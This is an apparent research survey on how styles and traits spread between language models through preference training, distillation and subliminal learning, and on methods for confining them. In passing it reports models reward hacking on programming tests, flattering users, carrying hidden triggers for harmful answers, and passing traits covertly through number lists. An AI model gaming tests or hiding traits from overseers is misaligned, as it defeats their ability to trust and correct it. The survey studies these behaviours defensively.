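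In preference training, by contrast, traits often grew from round to round, sometimes to an extreme, while the answers stayed fairly coherent. The researchers used DPO, with the latest model's answers as the preferred ones and the original model's as the rejected ones, and continued each round from the previous model's weights. Restarting each round from the original model mostly stopped the growth. No real users took part, and the setup assumes that people always prefer the newer model's answers. Still, it resembles what a company does when it keeps updating one chatbot on its users' ratings, so a trait seems most likely to grow out of control in this kind of training.

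The third route is harder to test. In the closest experiment, Roe and colleagues had models write free-form documents instead of chat replies, and a trait grew in 12 of 270 trials. But their datasets were many orders of magnitude smaller than a base model's training text. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) also provides a counterexample, in which a measure of gender bias generally increased over rounds of training on synthetic text but stayed roughly level when the training text was human-written. Imitation can therefore amplify some traits without any reward.

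### Inheritance between model families

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that style passes between model families. The researchers trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written an answer, and it was right 97.1 percent of the time. A classifier trained on answers with the punctuation removed and the words shuffled was still right 88.9 percent of the time, so much of the difference lies in the choice of words.

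The researchers then tuned base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues. The classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. They also tuned one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier told the copies apart 98.9 percent of the time. In these tests, the tuning data affected a model's style more than the base model did.

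*Asking Back* (2026) found that conversational habits, such as ending an answer with a clarifying question, also passed by distillation into models from the Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families.

It is harder to identify the teacher of a released model. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compared each model with an earlier version of itself. For every candidate teacher, they calculated

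score = average log-probability of the teacher's text under the later model − the same average under the earlier model

The teacher whose text became most predictable between the two versions gets the highest score. The method picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven models known to have learned from it. But when the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method failed for every model. The results are therefore better evidence that models learn a teacher's way of reasoning than that they learn the style of its final answers.

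Rawat and colleagues also tested models whose training is less well known. DeepSeek-R1 was the best match for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which came out two months later. They call these results preliminary because real models may have had several teachers.

The similarity between Claude and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 is well measured but unexplained. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on customer-service tasks. A judge model rated how similar each model's wording was to Sonnet 4.5's on a scale from 1 to 5. The thinking version of Kimi-K2 scored 3.65, compared with 2.70 for GPT-5 and 3.85 for Anthropic's own Opus 4.1. Claude and Kimi-K2 both often used "Excellent!" and "Perfect!" and tended to make the same optional checks.

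Yang and colleagues tested their method by tuning a Qwen model on 200 of Claude's sessions. Its tool-use habits became more like Claude's and less like DeepSeek-R1's. Training on another model's outputs can therefore produce this kind of similarity, but so could shared training text or similar rewards. The researchers interpret the similarity as inheritance, but their evidence does not establish this.

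Users' guesses about copying, like those about DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, are even weaker if they rest only on shared phrases, because models can sound alike without copying each other. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of their classifier's training, it attributed 82.8 percent of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, but it had to choose among five other models. In the same kind of test, it attributed 76 percent of DeepSeek-V3's answers to Microsoft's Phi-4. The two models came out in the same month, so DeepSeek is very unlikely to have copied Phi-4, and a common source is a better explanation. *Antislop* (2025) groups models by the words and phrases they overuse most, but such a grouping can't show which model learned from which.

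A model can even pick up another's style without training. In *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), a model that took over a conversation from another shifted towards the previous model's style. Paraphrasing the earlier turns removed much of the shift. Fair comparisons between models therefore require fresh conversations.

### Traits in data that never mentions them

In these cases the style was visible in the training text. Cloud and others reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a trait can also pass through data that never mentions it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

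1. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves cats, and the researchers ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They train a student, which starts as a copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists without the system prompt.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student model often names the teacher model's favorite animal. Cloud and others found this effect consistently in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in an open Qwen model.

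The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student named the cat 3 percent of the time when all its weights were trained, compared with 87 percent when it was trained with the smallest possible LoRA addition. Feng and colleagues also produced the effect by training all the weights on far more data, which is evidence against Nief and colleagues' earlier conclusion that it was an artefact of LoRA.

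Context also affects how often the trait appears, as it did for goblins. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student model, under Qwen's default system prompt, on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With that prompt, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50 percent of its answers about favourite animals. Without any system prompt, it did so in about 13 percent, close to the original model's 9 percent.

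Cloud and others concluded that the teacher and student must share a starting model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this on very small models that differed in their initial random weights, the order of their training data, or both. It measured how much more probability the student assigned to the teacher's animal than a control trained on neutral numbers did.

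| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared starting model, but it is tiny without one. It may vanish in larger models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction.

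*Beyond Owls* (2026) found a similar effect with ordinary answers instead of lists of numbers. A teacher model that was very good at counting letters answered unrelated instructions, and a student model trained on those answers became better at counting letters. In the most successful setup, the student reached 59.8 percent accuracy, compared with about 27 percent for the original model. A student from a different model family did not improve.

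Hidden transfer is therefore mainly a concern when a company trains a new model on rollouts from its earlier ones, since the models may share a base. Between companies, a style should pass mostly through visible wording. Feng and colleagues describe an apparent exception, in which a preference passed between model families through ordinary answers even after a filter had removed every reference to its subject. Follow-up work found that people and AI judges could often still spot traces of the preference in the text.

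### What a keyword filter can miss

Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, tested what happens when a model with a hidden trait is barred from using the characters that reveal it, one after another. They used system prompts to give small Qwen and Llama models a favourite animal or an emotion, then asked for lists in six wordless formats, such as numbers or punctuation. They looked for the character that the trait made most overrepresented at a given position, banned it, and had the model write new lists. Of the 192 combinations of model, trait and format, 131 had such a character. In 102 of those, another character became overrepresented after the ban.

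The researchers also banned whole output formats. When they banned every digit, a model with a preference for snails wrote "Snail" again and again. When they banned the name, it wrote "snai", and when they banned the first three letters, it wrote "snill" and "snoo". When the trait came instead from fine-tuning on questions about favourite animals, it depended on the first fragment of the animal's name, and banning that fragment blocked the last way of expressing the trait that the researchers could measure. A one-word tic learned in training may therefore be easier to block than a broad manner such as playfulness.

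Kim and Choi then trained students on number lists from two teachers, one that favored ravens and one that favored snails. Banning four features of the lists left 64 percent of the usual transfer, and banning fourteen left 26 percent. After the wider ban, the difference in character frequencies between the two teachers' lists was still 81 percent of its original size. The visible effect of a filter on the data is therefore a poor guide to what a student will learn from it. Replacing the activity of the few attention heads that carried the trait into the teacher's output cut the transfer by about half. These student results come from one pair of animals and one small model.

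The bans applied while the teacher was writing, whereas a keyword filter normally deletes finished examples. Deletion alone can't make the teacher express a trait in a different way, because the teacher doesn't write anything new. The trait could show up in a different way if the developer asked the teacher to rewrite the deleted answers without the forbidden word.

Deleting every answer that contains "goblin" has a different weakness, because it leaves equally whimsical answers that don't contain the word. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that student models sometimes develop a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's. A developer who filtered out "goblin" and then counted only that word could miss an increase in "imp". The filter is still worth using, since the visible word is the easiest part of the habit to copy, but the developer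 also has to test the trained model for related words.

On-policy distillation bypasses text filters because the student learns from the teacher's token probabilities rather than its text. Tang and colleagues removed any text that mentioned the target animal, but the preference still passed to the student. The teacher had placed words related to the animal among its ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. Excluding the names of ten animals from the training calculation sharply reduced the transfer but did not end it.

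## Can a style be confined during training?

Besides deleting every answer that contains a telltale word, a developer can try to stop a style from spreading by changing the balance of the data, the prompts that go with it, the model's activations during training, or the training objective. Researchers have tested all of these methods, mostly on small open models, and each has a drawback.

### Filtering and rebalancing the data

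In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) planted unwanted habits in Olmo 3's public tuning data to compare filtering with other methods. One habit was mentioning goblins. To plant it, they rewrote the answers to 5 percent of the SFT prompts and made new preference pairs for 5 percent of the DPO prompts, with the goblin answer marked as preferred. Llama 3.1 8B, after training on this data, mentioned goblins in half of its answers to benchmark questions.

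Their filter removed the tokens that a detector linked to a habit and kept the rest of each answer. It was less reliable than the other methods against broad habits such as cheerfulness and formality, which don't depend on particular words.

Filtering worked better on formatting. Ordinary preference tuning on the Olmo data makes the model use more bold type, emojis, tables, horizontal lines and em dashes. The best filters brought these close to their post-SFT levels with little loss of accuracy, but they rarely affected only their target. Some detectors trained to spot one kind of formatting also responded to others, so filtering out bold type could also make tables and emojis rarer. Detectors built from sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many narrow features, were more selective but removed less formatting overall.

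Filtering the data for one training stage also can't undo what the model learned in an earlier one. Bhalla and colleagues removed preference pairs that contained a questionable kind of fan fiction, but preference tuning still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They found many more such examples in the data from the earlier SFT stage, so preference tuning was probably strengthening a habit the model already had.

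Filtering training data by its source sometimes helps. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traced a harmful habit in OLMo 2 to particular preference pairs. Deleting those pairs cut the behaviour by 63 percent, and swapping their preferred and rejected responses cut it by 78 percent. Removing all data from the problematic source models cut it by 85 percent, perhaps because this also removed bad pairs that the search had missed. These methods don't help with traits that leave no visible sign in the text, and *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that tracing a behaviour to its training examples doesn't reliably catch such traits either.

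Filtering does the most harm when the removed answers also teach something useful. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, ran six tests in which 95 percent of the examples combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one. One test had French answers written in capital letters, and another had confident answers in a poetic style. Training only on the clean 5 percent taught much less of the wanted trait. Training longer on those examples taught more of it, but in some tests many of the resulting answers were too poor to score.

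Rebalancing avoids this loss by keeping all the examples and repeating the clean ones. Dymkiewicz and colleagues raised the clean examples' share of training from 5 to 25 percent this way, but they combined it with a method that works on the prompts.

### Asking for the unwanted style

Inoculation prompting keeps the unwanted examples but adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait. The instruction accounts for the trait, so training is less likely to make it part of the model's general behaviour. The developer removes the instruction after training. Betley and colleagues' experiment worked similarly, since training on insecure code did no wider harm when the user in the examples had asked for it.

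In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tried to separate two habits by training GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. After training without an added instruction, the model also answered unrelated requests in capitalised Spanish. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals. The separation wasn't perfect in GPT-4.1, since the Spanish instruction also made capitals less frequent, but this did not happen with a smaller Qwen model.

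In another experiment, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, the model answered in Spanish about 60 percent of the time and in French about 40 percent. Adding the instruction to only the Spanish half made the model answer reliably in French. This experiment is closer to the problem of an overrepresented style, and suggests that a developer who can label the examples of that style doesn't have to delete them.

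Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, offer a rough formula for how much of a trait the model still learns:

change in the trait = k × (T − E)

The change is in the trait's level under ordinary prompts. T is the trait's level in the example answers, and E is its level in the original model's answers when that model gets the instruction. The factor k is how much of training's effect carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it. Across 32 combinations of traits, examples and instructions, k was usually close to 1.

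Suppose the example answers score 80 out of 100 for playfulness, and the original model scores 20 normally and 75 when instructed to be playful. If k is 1, training with the instruction raises the model's normal score by 5 points, to 25. Training without it would raise the score to 80. If an instruction produces more of a trait than the examples contain, training with it should push the normal score below its starting point, and Wichers and colleagues saw one such case.

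The method can fail because the formula also applies to traits the developer wants to keep. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and brief. Inoculating against brevity preserved nearly all of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. When they used answers that were both empathetic and playful, inoculating against playfulness worked, but it also kept the model from learning empathy. Playful answers tend to be empathetic too, so the instruction to be playful had already produced much of the empathy, and training had little to add. A developer who wanted to keep a chatbot's warmth but lose its jokes could run into the same problem.

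Inoculation works much better with some instructions than others, so Wichers and colleagues recommend trying several on the untrained model and choosing the one that brings out the unwanted trait most strongly. In four tests, the correlation between how strongly an instruction brought out the trait and how well it worked as an inoculation was between 0.57 and 0.90. Even small changes in wording could make an instruction much less effective. When the aim was to stop a model from endorsing users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

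In the same test, instructions that asked for praise reduced only the praise, and the model still endorsed the wrong answers. Inoculating a model against a gushing tone may therefore not reduce the underlying sycophancy.

Some traits are hard to bring out with any instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposes supplying such a trait through a small trained addition to the model, which the developer removes after training.

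A trait can also return without being requested in the prompt. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained model still gave harmful answers under some harmless system prompts, so testing only with the usual prompt would have made the method look more effective than it was.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduce such leaks with a method called stratified inoculation prompting, which adds rebalancing. They repeat the clean examples until they make up a quarter of the training data, and pair them with varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait. The remaining examples get the inoculation instruction. In all six tests, the unwanted trait leaked less than after plain inoculation, and on average the model kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the clean examples but leaving the inoculation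 instruction on them also helped, though less. In a comparison on one task, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* found that the stratified method leaked less and kept more of the wanted trait than plain instructions, rephrased instructions or adapters.

The clean examples have to show the wanted trait. When those in the French test were neither French nor capitalised, the model barely learned to use French. Mistaking mixed examples for clean ones increased leaks substantially, but giving clean examples the inoculation instruction did little harm. It is therefore better to accept only the examples that are almost certainly clean and repeat them often. This reduced leaks even when the accepted examples made up just 1 percent of the data.

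### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and others worked on a model's activations instead of its prompts. Their method compares answers that show a trait with answers that don't:

persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

A developer can use the vector to screen data by measuring how far each example's activations point in its direction and removing the examples that score highest. *Concept Influence* (2026) tested this screening on data that made models malicious. The screening worked well when the harmful examples were similar to the test questions, as with medical advice, but sometimes failed completely when they were school mathematics problems. It might also miss a conversational style that a model picks up from technical answers.

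In preventative steering, the developer adds a multiple of the vector to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already induces the trait, the weights need to change less to produce it. Inoculation prompting follows the same logic but uses an instruction instead of changing the activations directly.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained three models on data that taught them to flatter users or make things up. Without steering, the models scored 89 to 100 percent for the trait they had learned. The table shows their scores with the strongest steering tested and how often harmful requests succeeded on a standard safety test.

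| Model | Flattery score with steering | Making-things-up score with steering | Harmful requests that succeeded after training on made-up answers, without and with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Steering prevented only part of each trait, and it changed how often the models refused harmful requests far more than how often they made things up. The change in refusals was an improvement here, and much of it may have repaired damage from the training data. But when the researchers steered Llama against flattery, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8.2 to 11.9 percent. General knowledge scores moved by at most 2.1 points as the strength of the steering varied, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed both the improvement and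 the rise. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small rise in Llama may be chance.

A detector for a trait can also correct the reward directly. Bhalla and colleagues call this reward shaping and write it as

new reward = old reward − λ × trait score

where λ sets the strength of the correction. It was among the best methods for reducing formatting. It was also the only one that fairly consistently restored refusals of harmful requests, which preference tuning on the Olmo data had weakened, without making the models refuse more harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement on that task. Steering first needed a redesign, because the model seemed to learn a way around it, and the vector had less effect on the model after training than before.

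### Protecting the default style

Zhao and colleagues, who proposed the Persona Hierarchy Model, take a different approach. Their persona-preserving regularization doesn't target the unwanted style at all. It lets the model learn freely under the training prompt while penalising any change in its answers under a reference prompt, usually the default one. For SFT, the quantity that training minimises is

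L(θ) = −E[log f_θ(y | s_train, x)] + E[KL(f₀(· | s_ref, x) ‖ f_θ(· | s_ref, x))]

Here f_θ is the model being trained, f₀ is a frozen copy of the original, x is the request, y is the example answer, s_train is the training prompt, and s_ref is the reference prompt. E is an average over the data. The first term is the usual SFT objective, and the second is a KL penalty that applies only under the reference prompt.

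A simpler version, called replay, needs no extra term. The developer uses the original model to answer requests under the default prompt, then mixes these answers into the training data.

Zhao and colleagues tested both versions on the goblin habit that had spread widely when they trained it under "You are a helpful assistant".

| Model and method | Goblins under the training prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
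|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary SFT | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, KL term | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, replay | 62.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary SFT | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, KL term | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, replay | 64.7% | 5.4% |

The habit stayed just as strong where the researchers wanted it and nearly disappeared under other prompts. There were more than a dozen of these, and the method directly protects only the default one. The rest, such as a noir detective and a string of gibberish, played no part in training. The method worked less well against reward hacking, which still appeared in 24.5 percent of Llama's answers under other prompts, down from 87.1 percent.

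The KL term requires running the frozen model alongside the new one, and replay requires generating and training on extra answers. A bigger limitation for a chatbot company is that most tuning is meant to change how the chatbot answers by default. The method suits a company adding an optional personality to a finished chatbot, as OpenAI did with Nerdy, better than one still deciding how its chatbot should sound.

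The researchers also adapted the penalty to RL and tested it on the programming problems on which ordinary RL had taught Qwen3-4B to cheat. They compared it with inoculation prompting and with an ordinary KL penalty, which limits how much the model changes under the training prompt itself. The table shows results under the programmer prompt used in training and with no system prompt.

| Method | Correct, programmer prompt | Cheated, programmer prompt | Correct, no system prompt | Cheated, no system prompt |
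|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 38.0% | 0.0% | 43.3% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary RL | 45.4% | 49.8% | 43.3% | 41.8% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.0% | 0.0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 42.7% | 40.0% | 23.3% |
| Persona-preserving penalty | 44.2% | 0.2% | 45.1% | 0.0% |

Persona-preserving regularization clearly beat inoculation prompting here, but its advantage over the ordinary KL penalty is less certain. Both penalties stopped the cheating, and the 3.5-point difference in correct answers under the programmer prompt is about five of the 150 test problems. Zhao and colleagues, who were testing their own method, report results for four strengths of their penalty but only one strength of the ordinary penalty and one inoculation instruction, so the other two methods might have done better with more tuning.

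In RL, unlike in SFT, the penalty removed the unwanted behaviour even under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that SFT examples teach a habit directly, whereas in RL a model must first exploit the loophole by chance before the reward can reinforce it, and the penalty makes that less likely. If so, using the penalty while rewarding a playful personality might weaken the personality as well as its spread. Nobody has tested the penalty on a style learned through RL, which is how OpenAI believes ChatGPT's references to goblins began.

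### What the developer has to know beforehand

Filters, inoculation prompts and persona vectors all require the developer to identify the unwanted style before training. A vague idea of it may not be enough. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), inoculation stopped a student model from inheriting its teacher's favourite animal only when the instruction was specific enough about the preference. But a partial description was enough in one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, where an instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token" blocked a hidden trigger for harmful answers. One version that worked called the behaviour only "unusual", not harmful. Instructions that didn't mention the trigger worked much less well, so the researchers still had to know that something in the prompt set the behaviour off.

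Developers can predict some habits by examining the data before training. Bhalla and colleagues looked for features that were more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, and predicted that preference tuning would strengthen them. Across the whole dataset, these predictions accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in how the features changed. For habits tied to one kind of request, they accounted for 58 percent, partly because such requests often made up only about 0.1 percent of the data.

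Finding a narrow habit didn't make it easy to remove. The search found four, including flattery in answers about physics and made-up links in answers on sensitive topics. The best method for each habit reduced it on average, but only the reduction in made-up links was statistically significant. Flattery in physics answers was probably hard to separate from the model's general tendency to flatter, which was already strong after SFT.

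Developers who use persona-preserving regularization don't have to name a style, but they do have to choose a default worth protecting. If the starting model already mentions goblins in ordinary answers, the penalty will preserve those mentions too.

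## Can developers isolate a style after release?

Filters, inoculation prompts and KL penalties help a developer who spots a problem before or during training. Often nobody notices a style until the public is already using the chatbot. The argument that developers cannot easily isolate it by then has four premises:

- The style is in weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so changing them changes other things.
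- The chatbot's answers do not reveal which examples or rewards caused the style.
- System prompts and output filters suppress the style only where the developer applies them.
- Retraining is slow, and the next model is often already in training.

People usually argue for these points separately. In its account of the goblins, OpenAI warned that RL "does not guarantee that learned behaviors stay neatly scoped". Riedl made the point about slow retraining. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi makes the broadest version of the claim about shared weights, writing that "All knobs that you turn generalize", so solving one problem often creates another. The post is about the welfare of Claude models, and thezvi does not test this general maxim on style.

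The premise about hidden causes concerns tracing a style. The other three concern confining or removing it.

### Tracing a style to its cause

OpenAI traced the source of the goblins about four months after first measuring them, but it needed its own records of personality settings, reward scores and training examples. People who see only a chatbot's answers don't have these records.

Studies of a chatbot's output can show that a style has changed without showing why. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, makes this point about Graphite's research on AI writing. Gregory Druck, Graphite's chief AI officer, told Franzen that developers probably use "targeted evals" to remove well-known habits, but he called this a guess.

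OpenAI began its second analysis only after GPT-5.4, so the four months don't show how hard the tracing was. The investigation also produced new tools for auditing behaviour, so another trace might be faster. But a single odd noun is about the easiest style to trace. An engineer has publicly explained Claude's dense prose, but no figures are public.

Finding the cause of a habit doesn't remove it from a model that is already trained, as the case of GPT-5.5 showed. Developers can also suppress a habit without knowing its cause, and several of the remedies below work this way.

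### Prompts that change more than one quality

The quickest remedy is an instruction in the system prompt, like the one telling GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention goblins, but it works only while it stays in the prompt. *Antislop* says that telling a model to avoid a list of words has limited effect and may backfire, because the instruction mentions them.

A developer could ask for a different style instead, but that can change other qualities too. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 style words that designers often put in chatbot prompts, such as "friendly" and "concise". GPT-5-mini and two small open models answered the opening messages of conversations with and without an instruction such as "Please be concise in your response." A judge model chose which of the two answers showed a given quality more strongly. A win rate of 50 percent means the instruction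 made no difference to that quality.

Concise answers won on expertise only 25.6 percent of the time and on helpfulness only 23.2 percent. Some effects were asymmetric. For example, asking for expertise made answers seem more efficient, but asking for efficiency made them seem less expert.

Part of this comes from what the words mean. A short answer has less room to show expertise, even when a human expert writes it. The judge may also have treated length as a sign of quality, since longer answers tended to score higher on friendliness and empathy. The study is good evidence that styles are hard to change one at a time through a prompt, but only indirect evidence that they share weights.

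Cho and colleagues then tried two ways to repair five strong side effects. One was to ask for the lost quality in the prompt ("Please be concise and expert"). The other was steering, which adds a vector for the lost quality to the model's activations as it generates text. The table gives win rates against answers written with no style instruction.

| Style requested, and quality it reduced | Requested style: alone | With added instruction | With steering | Reduced quality: alone | With added instruction | With steering |
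|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, expert | 81% | 48% | 37% | 28% | 71% | 66% |
| Efficient, helpful | 53% | 39% | 32% | 29% | 95% | 94% |
| Curious, empathetic | 82% | 93% | 94% | 44% | 88% | 82% |
| Engaging, impartial | 98% | 99% | 95% | 30% | 48% | 47% |
| Polite, efficient | 70% | 98% | 96% | 44% | 64% | 46% |

For the first two pairs, the repair undid the requested style. With steering, answers meant to be concise were less concise than answers written without any request for brevity. For the other three pairs, the answers kept nearly all of the requested style or showed more of it. Some pairs of qualities are therefore more entangled than others. Steering takes more work than adding a word to the prompt, and it did no better in nearly every comparison.

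These five pairs were among the worst the researchers found. The larger models behind commercial chatbots may separate styles better, since GPT-5-mini showed only weak side effects in task-oriented conversations. The experiments also added a style by request, whereas a developer repairing a chatbot wants to remove one it learned in training.

### Blocking phrases as the model writes

A company that runs its own chatbot can filter every answer, so it matters less to that company that filters work only where someone applies them. Filtering without spoiling the text is harder. Banning a single token can block words that the filter was not meant to remove. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", a ban on the word's first token also blocks "cat". *Antislop* reports that banning 8,000 patterns this way reduced writing quality to 28 out of 100.

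Their own sampler waits until a whole unwanted phrase has appeared, goes back to its first token, makes that token less likely and chooses again. The rule is

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. At 0.1 the token becomes a tenth as likely, and at 0.5 a hundred-thousandth. Below full strength, a word can still appear where little else fits, such as "tapestry" in an essay about tapestries. The sampler can also block constructions such as "It's not X, it's Y".

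At full strength, the sampler removed every listed pattern without lowering writing quality. But it cut the model's speed by 69 to 96 percent, so an answer would take roughly 3 to 25 times as long. It also doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who runs an open model without the sampler still gets the patterns.

### Retraining a model on single words

Changing the weights avoids that delay and provides the strongest counterexample to the premise about shared weights. Suppressing a favourite word takes a large change, which can easily damage a model. If a storytelling model names its princess "Elara" 90 percent of the time and the developer wants 1 percent, the odds have to fall from 9:1 to 1:99, a factor of 891.

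The *Antislop* researchers limit the damage with a method called final token preference optimization (FTPO). They cut off a story just before the unwanted word, for example after "Once upon a time, Princess". They mark "Elara" as rejected and names such as "Nadia" and "Freya" as acceptable. Training then minimises, in simplified form,

loss = preference term + λ₁ × (excess change in the listed names' scores)² + λ₂ × (change in every other token's score)²

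The preference term drops to zero once the acceptable names lead "Elara" by a set margin, so it stops widening the gap. The last term penalises changes to the rest of the vocabulary. The researchers also froze most of the network and trained only its last five layers and its output layer.

On Gemma 3 12B, FTPO removed 83 to 92 percent of the listed patterns and kept writing quality within 1 percent of the original. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge stayed within 1 to 3 percent of the original. DPO on the same examples removed slightly less and lowered writing quality by 6 to 15 points. Shared weights make a style harder to isolate, but a carefully limited update can still suppress thousands of phrases at once with little effect on other abilities.

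The method suits phrases because a phrase has a first token. A warm, playful or dense style has no single starting token because it involves choices throughout an answer. The removal rate also counts only the listed patterns, so it would not show whether the model had replaced "Elara" with another overused name.

*Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning* (2026) describes a method that needs no list. After SFT, an extra training step brings the overall distribution of a model's answers closer to that of its training text. By one measure of distance, the match was 49 percent better than with SFT alone. The step also raised scores for creativity, coherence and clarity, and left no overused phrases of the kind the researcher checked for. The method might change a broad style as well as single words if the developer has enough text in the style they want. But the scores measure writing,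 so they give little evidence of how the method affects a chatbot's coding or medical advice.

### Removed or only suppressed?

A chatbot can stop showing a habit in its answers while the habit remains in its weights. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) compares unlearning, which means training a model to lose something it has learned, for dangerous knowledge and for toxic language. It argues that these are different problems because models represent them differently. A method that removes facts well may therefore fail to remove a conversation style.

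Toxic language is the closer parallel to style. The paper cites work by Lee and others, which found that DPO leaves the parts of the model that promote toxic language largely intact and makes many small changes elsewhere that steer the activations around them. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) notes, citing other research, that a handful of fine-tuning steps can undo safety training. Developers keep updating their models, so a suppressed style might likewise come back after an unrelated update.

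Such a return isn't inevitable. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, deliberately gave models one of two faults. Some cheated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a hint, and others gave harmful answers to many kinds of question after training on insecure code. The researchers judged each remedy by whether it suppressed the fault immediately, kept it suppressed after further training, and preserved the model's general ability. Their method, PEARL, did well on all three in models from two families, with 4 and 20 billion parameters. The faults stayed suppressed even when the researchers trained the models again on the data that had caused them. Nobody has run the same test on a conversational style, which may be harder to define and judge than cheating.

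In the paper on deceptive behaviours, researchers collect a model's own answers to the same question in a neutral context and under pressure to deceive, such as an instruction to keep the user happy. They keep the pairs in which the answer changes but the model's belief does not, then train the model to remove the difference. A developer could do the same with a style that appears only in some contexts, using the model's plain answers as the target, but if the style appears everywhere, there are no plain answers to use.

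Weight editing removes parts of the network instead of training it. In *From Latents to Wires* (2026), the developer describes an unwanted trait, such as a false identity, in a sentence, and a language model judges which answers show it. The method then searches for components, such as attention heads, that it can cut to remove the trait while preserving other abilities. A model may produce one trait in several ways, so if the trait reappears through different components, the method records the new route and keeps searching. It also tests whether the cut has damaged reasoning, writing, coding or knowledge. A trait with many routes would probably need a larger cut, which makes damage more likely. Playfulness seems more likely than a false name to have many routes.

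### From Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5

The best measurements of a commercial chatbot losing a habit are two comparisons of Claude Opus 5 with its successor. Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, published one on 26 September 2026, using answers the models gave there in August and September. IT之家's *AI 写作特征减少* (2026) reports Arena's figures. Graphite published the other on 1 October, using articles on 9,974 topics that human writers had covered before ChatGPT existed.

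| Measure | Measured by | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | Arena | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| Semicolons per 1,000 words | Arena | 6.10 | 1.64 |
| Words per sentence | Arena | 12.14 | 10.03 |
| Words per answer | Arena | 453 | 481 |
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | Graphite | 2.92 | 0.015 |
| Difference from human word use (0 = identical) | Graphite | 0.064 | 0.052 |
| Mannered prose (0 to 100) | Graphite | 16.75 | 10.57 |
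| Overused words and patterns | Graphite | 2,666 | 2,548 |

In Arena's data, the average number of em dashes fell from about seven per answer to fewer than one for every two answers, so a developer can remove a noticeable habit almost completely with new training.

The two sets of figures also show how much em dash use depends on context. Opus 5 used em dashes about five times as often in chat as in Graphite's articles, where Graphite found that it used them about as often as human writers do. Opus 5.5 nearly stopped using them in articles, even though Opus 5 had not overused them there. If Anthropic discouraged em dashes mainly in chat, this would be another case of training in one setting spreading to others.

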